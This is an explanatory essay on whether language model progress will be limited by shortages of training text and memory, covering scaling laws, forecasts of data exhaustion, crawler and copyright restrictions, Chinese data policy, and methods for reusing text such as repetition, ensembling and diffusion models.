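# Limits on data and memory in AI systems, and whether developers will restrict them for safety

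## What data and memory mean for an AI system

The AI systems in wide use today are built around language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. They have become more capable partly because developers gave them more text to learn from and more room to hold information while they work. Will a shortage of data or memory stop them from improving? And will developers restrict what their systems learn, remember or can reach for safety?

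Whether developers will run into limits on data and memory is a separate question from whether they will choose to restrict them for safety. The two are easy to confuse because both concern a model that has less than it might have had. But a developer with plenty of text can still leave some of it out, so an estimate of how much text exists doesn't help predict whether a company will delete virology papers from its training set.

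### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. The number of words per token varies with the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) use 0.8. Three quarters of a word per token is a reasonable approximation.

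The model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with fixed rules of arithmetic that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program gives the model passages of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent.

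Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. Later stages, together called post-training, adjust the same parameters with other kinds of feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct, so it learns from its own attempts. According to heise online's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training. The international scientific review it covers, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that many developers now use extra computation when a model answers, and that they routinely use AI tools to write synthetic training data.

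### Where the information sits

A model stores what it learned in training across billions of numbers called parameters, with no separate entry that a person could find and delete. Its context window is the set of tokens it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, any documents supplied, and its own output so far. Kaplan and colleagues gave most of their models a window of 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of print. Anything else has to be kept in external memory, meaning files, notes or databases outside the parameters, which a system can search and, if its developer allows it, write to.

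Natural Questions, an older test of factual questions, gives some idea of how much it helps a system to look things up. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave the test to a model called Chinchilla. With 64 sample questions in its context but no documents to consult, Chinchilla answered 35.5 per cent correctly. The best system of the time that could consult documents reached 54.4 per cent. The paper also cites earlier work in which adding a searchable text collection was roughly equivalent to increasing the training data tenfold. So data and memory can, to some extent, make up for shortages of each other.

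### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Researchers call a fitted formula for such a curve a scaling law. The one that set the terms for the later argument about data comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

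$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor: language is never wholly predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the penalty for having trained on too little text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the penalties shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues put them at 0.34 and 0.28, with $E$ at 1.69.

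With an exponent of 0.28, improving a model through data alone takes much more data. To halve the data penalty, $B/D^{\beta}$, a developer must double $D^{\beta}$, which means multiplying $D$ by $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12. Halving it again takes another factor of 12, or about 144 times the original text. The floor and the penalty for model size do not change.

The figure of 12 is probably too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original results off a published chart, repeated the fit and got a clearly different answer. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had caused the difference by stopping too early. The corrected data exponent is about 0.37, which means that halving the penalty takes 6.7 times the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds for an exponent of one third, which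 would mean 8 times the data. These differences are large for anyone buying data, but on all three figures each further halving takes several times as much data as the last.

### Why the need for data grows with the square root of compute

Training cost follows a simple rule. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the program works out the correction, as *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) explains. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is

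$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule's estimate with a detailed count for six model sizes. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

With $C$ fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split is the point where shifting a little of the budget from one to the other gains exactly as much as it loses, and calculus puts that point where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. If the two exponents are nearly equal, as they seem to be, this condition keeps $D$ and $N$ in a constant ratio $r$. Putting $N = D/r$ into the cost rule gives $C = 6D^2/r$, and therefore

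$$D = \sqrt{rC/6}.$$

A hundred times the computation calls for about ten times the text and a model ten times as large. If the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unequal, the amount of text $D$ grows with computation $C$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where the power is 0.54 in the original fit and 0.49 in the corrected one. The estimated ratio $r$ is about 20 tokens per parameter.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best dataset size grows only as $C^{0.27}$, so 10,000 times the computation would need only 12 times the text. Under the square-root rule, it needs 100 times the text. If the 2020 estimate were right, hardly anyone would worry about running out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs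 of every length, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction at full size by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times as large, and comparing the two. The loss figures below come from applying the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to both models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

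| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters ($N$) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens ($D$) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computation ($6ND$) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for model size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its number of parameters. The gap in predicted loss looks tiny, but it corresponds to a difference of more than seven points on the examination, so it is risky to infer capability directly from loss. Some of the gain may also have come from a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text.

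How far to trust the ratio of 20 is less clear. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, redid the fit under each reading, and still got about 20. But that is a check on the old data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted newer sets of training runs and found that the formula errs where model size and data are far out of balance, because it treats the two penalties as independent. Their remedy is to raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power:

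$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

When $k = 1$, this formula reduces to the 2022 law. The change cuts prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of the tests, and at the largest computing budgets the best ratios under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. The figure of 20 is best treated as a good summary of experiments at modest scale.

Commercial developers have another reason to depart from the ratio, which minimises loss for a given *training* budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that developers deliberately go far beyond it, a practice called overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for every user afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by a factor of ten. Overtraining pushes the demand for text well above the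 square-root rule.

### What "unlimited" can mean

All datasets and storage devices are finite, so it is more useful to ask whether data or memory limits an AI system before computing power, money or the quality of its algorithms does.

If Chinchilla's developers had had unlimited fresh text and the means to train on it, the formula's data penalty would have fallen from 0.075 to zero, but the loss would have fallen only to 1.90 because of the floor and the model's size. Reducing it further would also take more parameters. With the corrected exponents, halving both penalties takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text, and so about 49 times the computation. A developer who can find seven times the text but can't pay for 49 times the computation is limited by money rather than data. Better algorithms would change the calculation. Liu and Gore expect changes in a model's design and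 data mix to alter the coefficients $A$ and $B$ but not the exponents.

Memory works in much the same way. Developers can lengthen a context window without finding new text, but the model has to compare each token with the tokens before it, so a longer window takes more computation. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, these comparisons were about 1 per cent of the work for a model of Chinchilla's width with a window of 1,024 tokens. At about 98,000 tokens, they would equal all the arithmetic done with the parameters.

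Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula assumes the model sees every token only once, whereas developers often repeat good text. The formula also describes only pretraining, leaving out post-training and external memory.

### Supply, cost and choice

Data and memory can be limited in three ways. A supply limit applies when the data do not exist or nobody can lawfully get them. For example, Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use private messages at scale, because of the law and because rival companies each hold only some of them. A cost limit applies when the data or memory is available but not worth its price, such as a context window so long that each answer costs more than a customer will pay. A choice limit applies when a developer has the data or memory and could afford to use it,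 but withholds it.

New methods can ease a limit caused by short supply, and cheaper chips can ease one caused by cost. A limit that a developer chooses lasts only as long as the developer keeps to it, and it does not bind competitors. Such a limit counts as a safety restriction only if safety is the reason for it. A company that filters out spam because spam makes models worse is not restricting data for safety, even if a safety filter would look identical.

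The scaling law also suggests why a choice of this kind might sacrifice little performance. Removing one token in a hundred from the training text raises the data penalty by about 0.4 per cent. But the formula counts all tokens alike, and average loss might barely change if a whole dangerous subject were removed. Only experiments with filtered data can show how well such a model can still answer questions about that subject.

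Views differ on whether a shortage of data will stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the public stock of human text at some 300 trillion tokens and expect developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. Liu and Gore think that once the text is good and varied enough, the number of training steps matters more than the amount of unique text, so developers can get more out of existing text. Others expect models to produce their own data by practising on tasks that a program can check. Still others think memory is the tighter constraint, since a system that starts each task afresh cannot build on experience, however much text it was trained on.

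Some people expect developers to keep dual-use data out of training altogether. This is material that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Others would limit what systems remember from task to task, arguing that a system with a long private history is harder to check. Sceptics of both expect competitive pressure to lead developers to leave the knowledge and the memory in and focus on controlling who can use them.

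## The case that human text will run short

The argument that human text will run short depends more on growth rates than on the exact size of the web. The largest training sets have been more than doubling every year, while the web probably grows by no more than a tenth. At those rates, developers will eventually need all the text on the web, and because their demand grows so quickly, even a large find of extra text would delay that only a little. The best-known version of the argument comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, who published a forecast in 2022 and revised it in 2024.

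### How much text there is

Nobody outside Google can count the pages in its search index directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from word frequencies. They measured what share of documents in a large web sample contained each of 100 words, then looked up how many pages Google reports for that word. If a word appears in one document in a hundred and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Using the counts on Google's ordinary website, instead of those it gives to programmers, would have roughly halved the estimate.

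The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

$$250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000 \div 4 \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The published median of 510 trillion is somewhat higher because it comes from a simulation in which every factor varies. The 95 per cent interval is 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is useless for training. One of the experiments behind the estimate got its best results from about a tenth of the original web crawl, and Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then multiply this share by roughly three to five, because a model can learn from good text more than once. The result is the effective stock, the amount of text adjusted for quality and repetition. With middle values of 20 per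 cent and four, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, the level on the paper's main chart. The paper's summary gives about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Most of the effective stock comes from counting the same text more than once. The distinct, usable text comes to only about 100 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about a seventh of that amount.

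As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much people write. They put the text uploaded to the internet at 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and 3,100 trillion since the internet began. Because that total includes text behind logins, they treat it as an upper bound on the size of the indexed web.

### When training sets would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues average two projections of demand for training data. One starts from about 10 trillion tokens and continues the historical trend, in which training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other applies the square-root rule to forecast computing budgets. Together they give a median date of 2028 for when a single training run would use the whole effective stock, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

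A simple example comes out close to this. Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and its computing budget grows fivefold each year. By the square-root rule its need for text grows by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24 times a year, and the time until it needs 300 trillion tokens is

$$\frac{\ln(300/15)}{\ln\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.7 \text{ years},$$

which is around the end of 2027. Changing the assumptions moves the date as follows.

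| Effective stock | Yearly growth in computation | Change in overtraining | Years from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 5 times | none | 3.7 |
| 100 trillion | 5 times | none | 2.4 |
| 1,000 trillion | 5 times | none | 5.2 |
| 300 trillion | 5 times | 5 times more | 2.7 |
| 300 trillion | 2 times | none | 8.6 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date it runs out by less than three years. The growth of computing budgets matters more. If they only doubled each year, the text would last into the 2030s. The assumed growth rate is therefore a better point on which to challenge the forecast than the count of web pages.

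Overtraining brings the date forward. With the computing budget fixed, a fivefold rise in tokens per parameter requires $\sqrt{5}$ times the text, which equals one year's growth in the example. Villalobos and colleagues likewise find that overtraining by a factor of five brings full use forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have brought it forward to 2025.

That most aggressive version has not come true, at least among developers that publish figures. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, including some synthetic text, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, a figure that includes images and video. The example's forecast for 2025 was 34 trillion, so the largest disclosed training sets were in line with it. But Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported only 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 that same year, so a competitive model could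 be trained on less than half the forecast amount. OpenAI and Google did not disclose figures for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so outsiders can't check the forecast against models like those.

The forecast has also been wrong before. The 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating data did less harm than expected. It is therefore reasonable to doubt the 2028 date. In the forecast's defence, the estimated stock grew thirtyfold but the date moved by only four years, which is what to expect if the amount of text used in training grows 2.4 times a year.

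A developer that had used all the available human text could still make progress by enlarging the model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would yield gains equivalent to as much as 100 times more computation before levelling off, or just under three years of growth if computing budgets grow fivefold a year. The corrected scaling law also suggests that more text would then reduce average loss only slightly. Extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it, the formula gives a data penalty of about 0.01 at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. Villalobos and colleagues think that growing investment in synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning will probably get round the shortage.

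### Fewer people writing in public

The forecast assumes that people will keep writing at about the same rate per head, but they may not. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum, but fewer than 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to 凤凰网's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article about AI using up the internet. The article also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors over 17 months, in which the most skilled and respected were the most likely to leave. The share of questions without an answer rose from 19.9 to 25.7 per cent.

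Programmers still ask many of those questions, but they now ask a chatbot, and only the company that runs it can see the questions. Chatbots replace question forums more directly than other kinds of site, so the same fall need not happen across the web.

Meanwhile, AI systems are writing more of the text that does appear in public. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) checked samples of web pages with a program that recognises typical AI wording. In July 2026 it found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of all pages and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The larger figure is less certain because, according to Pew, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date and those are not a random selection. But a separate study using the Internet Archive reached a similar figure of 35 per cent. Older human text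 is unaffected, but developers who want recent human writing have to separate it from a growing amount of machine text.

Companies could pay people to write more text, but cost would limit how much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. The wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

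### Text that exists but is closed to developers

Not every web page is available for training. Most developers have relied on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. It supplied about 80 per cent of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, an essay by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data. But Common Crawl's main crawl engineer called the archive's share of all web addresses "very, very small", as quoted in *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024).

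Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what not to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that these restrictions increased sharply between 2023 and 2024. In one year, owners closed off about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but blocking at the network level is harder to get around. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

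In the worked example, losing 5 per cent of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45 per cent brings it forward by about nine months. Refusals therefore change the forecast less than one might expect from the percentages. They also don't affect the copies of older pages that developers already hold. The greater loss is in quality, because the sites most likely to refuse are the well-maintained ones that publish new material.

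Copyright law has so far restricted how American developers get text more than whether they can train on it. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that buying printed books and scanning them was also lawful. The judge ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not lawful, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. In the same week another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, and he indicated better-prepared plaintiffs might win. Both were trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

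Since then, buying books has become a business. Sellers of used books report single orders of 1,000 to a million copies and a fivefold rise in sales within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 Chinese article on AI companies' bulk purchases. These quantities are still small for a training set. The average book has about 140,000 tokens in one collection that Villalobos and colleagues measured, so a million different books would add 0.14 trillion tokens, under 1 per cent of Llama 3's training data. Developers presumably want the books for their quality.

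Licences have a similar effect. News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Developers can buy access to text that a publisher has withheld, so the limit becomes what they can afford. Large companies can afford licences more easily than universities or small developers can, so paid access may reduce the number of competitors well before it slows the leaders.

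### The shortage of Chinese text

Text can be scarce in one language even when the world total is large. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites figures from the tracking firm W3Techs showing that 1.3 per cent of web content is in Chinese, compared with 49 per cent in English, 6 per cent in Spanish and 5 per cent in Japanese. If the same share holds for the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, there are fewer than 7 trillion tokens of raw Chinese text. If 20 per cent of that text is of usable quality, little more than 1 trillion tokens remain.

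These shares are uncertain, however. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of the English share that run from 20 to 59 per cent, and Google's index may cover Chinese sites poorly. Chinese developers can also train on English text, so their models needn't be short of text overall, but they are short of the knowledge and usage that people record mainly in Chinese. Much of this is in the abundant text on WeChat, a messaging service, and Douyin, a video platform. The two companies that control that text do not share it with outside developers, as Stan notes.

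The Chinese government has responded by treating data as infrastructure. In April 2026 it published a draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which aims to have tested datasets in key fields by the end of 2028 but sets no numerical target. The draft encourages leading companies to open their data to others in their industry, promotes synthetic data where real data is scarce, and proposes to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright". The government issued the final plan on 3 June. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) describes it as weaker than the draft and suggests that officials are struggling with intellectual property.

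*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) cites an official count of more than 35,000 high-quality datasets by June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes. At four bytes per token, that much plain text would be about 200 times the size of the indexed web, so nearly all of the data must be in other forms, such as images, video or machine readings. The plan covers fields like manufacturing, healthcare and autonomous driving. It may help factory robots a lot but do little for a chatbot that needs more good Chinese prose.

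According to Hoffman, official standards also require these datasets to have a "correct" viewpoint and to exclude content that violates socialist core values. A country that is short of text is therefore choosing to exclude some of it, which shows that scarcity doesn't prevent deliberate filtering. Its reasons are political, so this is not a safety restriction in the sense used here.

### "Peak data"

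Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument famous when he told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. This claim about growth fits the Epoch AI forecast well.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, went further, saying that developers had already "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in training and that this had happened in 2024, as TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports. The published figures don't support him. The known training sets of that year held around 15 trillion tokens, well short of the 100 trillion or so tokens of distinct usable text on the indexed web. He might have meant that developers had taken the best material, but he gave no numbers.

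Versions of this view remain common. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade, according to Stan. In 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean article on whether AI has anything left to learn, the Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeop says that large models have already covered most public web data. He adds that new text increasingly duplicates or reworks the old, so models learn less from each addition. His claim is more careful because it concerns the value of additional text and doesn't require the text to run out. However, the number of people who agree shouldn't count for much, because both articles also cite Epoch AI's forecast and much of the apparent consensus goes back to that one estimate.

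### Private text, audio and video

OpenMined rejects the idea of a shortage. It estimates in an essay that developers have used less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data, and that more than 180 zettabytes remain (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The essay does not derive the figure, and OpenMined's mission is to open up non-public data. More importantly, a count of bytes includes every copy of every film and every automatic log, most of which would be useless for training a language model. Many of the essay's examples also concern systems that consult a company's files while answering a question, which makes the systems more useful but adds nothing to their pretraining.

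The private stock is still large when counted in tokens, but no longer overwhelming. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold roughly a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps about the same. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web gives 3 quadrillion, which would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Their messaging figure is probably too low, because they convert an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens when their own rule gives about seven. Correcting it would lengthen the delay by a few months.

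Getting this text is the harder part, because the law restricts its use and rival companies each hold only some of it. Villalobos and colleagues call using it a grave violation of privacy, since people didn't expect a company to train on their messages. Most of it is also chat, and a model probably learns less from chat than from the same amount of filtered web text.

A developer's own chat logs are an exception, because one company holds them all. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, according to OpenMined. If prompts averaged 100 tokens, that would be about 90 trillion tokens a year, nearly the entire stock of distinct, usable web text. Much of this text would be repetitive or confidential, and many users would object to its use. Chat logs are still the private source that best fits the objection, and they are growing while public forums shrink.

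Audio and video are harder to value in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as 30 tokens and estimate that all online video comes to 1,350 trillion tokens, though their stated inputs multiply out to about 4,000 trillion. If the useful content of a video lies mainly in its speech, a second is worth no more than four or five tokens, and the larger total drops to around 600 trillion. Nobody knows which value is right for a model that has to reason in words. Unlike with text, people could make far more video whenever they liked. If every camera sensor manufactured in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as is now online. Storing and processing that footage would cost a great deal, and most of it would show nothing happening.

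## The case that existing text can be made to go further

Developers who can't get more text can train on the text they have several times, or have a model rewrite each document in new forms and train on the results. Both methods use more computation instead of more text, so the limit becomes the cost of computing rather than the supply of text. How much they help depends on how quickly a model stops learning from material it has already seen.

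### Repeating the same text

Until 2023 most developers trained large language models for a single epoch, meaning one full pass over the data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the effect of further passes. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

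To describe how repeats lose value, they replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with an effective number, $D'$:

$$D' = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $k$ the number of passes, and $r$ a fitted constant of about 15. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before.

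| Passes over the text | Effective tokens, as a multiple of $U$ | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts repetition, so multiplying it by 16 would count repetition twice. By this formula, sixteen passes over the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text would be worth about as much as 1,050 trillion distinct tokens. In the previous section's worked example, that delays the shortage by about a year and a half.

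### When repetition makes a model worse

Too many passes over the same text can harm a model, although in the 2023 formula they never do. The model begins to memorise the text's accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs of 44 passes, where the loss rose midway through training, and they left most such runs out when fitting the formula.

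Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kU)^{\beta}} + P\,(k-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. The last term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a larger model has more room to memorise. It eventually outgrows the gain from further training. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this law and more flexible versions to models of up to 1 billion parameters, then trained the configurations that competing laws recommended for the same text and computation. With 500 million distinct tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the 2023 law called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is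 better.) The most flexible version of the new law called for 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes, and gave 17.7.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, and compared each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens then fell to one half after a number of passes given roughly by

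$$k_{1/2} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where $D$ counts every token the model trains on, repeats included. That is about five passes at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at 25 passes, so the newer measurement is much less generous. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text had given.

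If repeated text is worth half as much as new text, five passes are worth three times the distinct text, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times. Villalobos and colleagues already allowed for a factor of three to five in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens, so if Chai and Xiong's results hold for much larger models, ordinary repetition adds almost nothing to that estimate.

Larger models may gain even less from repeated text. When Chai and Xiong held the text at 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. That number hardly changed when the text grew along with the model, but a developer who has run out of text can't add more. Going through one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss sharply compared with spreading the same repeats across the whole run.

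### Using more computation on a fixed text

These limits depend partly on how developers train their models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited. With the usual settings, both more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the model worse, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75.

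The first change that helped was stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. This discourages memorising, which makes weight decay a form of regularisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

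Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text with different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, and averaging combines them. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. By extending fitted curves to infinity, they estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would lower the loss to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that level. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

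An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every model in it has to process every question. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training a single small model on a mixture of the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

Training still takes a great deal of computation. Assuming the 16 passes that the paper's rule of thumb implies, training the ensemble of five took about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is about 10,000 times as many as a single pass over the same 200 million tokens would take with a model of the size Chinchilla's ratio prescribes. No developer could afford to multiply the computation for 15 trillion tokens by that much. The method makes more sense for subjects with little text. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter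 model repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. The ensemble averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, connect this work to the laws for repeated text. They reproduced the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues on 100 million tokens. Its loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at $10^{19}$ operations, then rose as compute increased. They attribute this partly to keeping weight decay and the learning rate the same at every scale. When they adjusted both to the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of passes, and added ensembles, the loss was 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much, and was still falling.

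Chai and Xiong also held their training recipe fixed, so with better settings, repetition could well keep helping for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. But the evidence for large gains comes from experiments on a few hundred million tokens, and Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times the size of the one in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but that is still far fewer tokens than Llama 3 was trained on.

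### Diffusion language models

Some researchers think the remedy is to use diffusion language models, which learn by filling in gaps rather than by predicting the next token, as ordinary "autoregressive" models do. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from a few to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the rest. Because each pass hides a different set of tokens, the model gets a slightly different exercise each time a passage is repeated.

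Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that on fresh text diffusion models need two to five times as much data as autoregressive ones for a given computing budget. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when text was repeated, autoregressive models led at first but diffusion models overtook them after enough passes, at every amount of data in the study. In a larger experiment, described in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues gave a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code and enough computation for about 150 passes. It overtook an autoregressive model trained under matched conditions.

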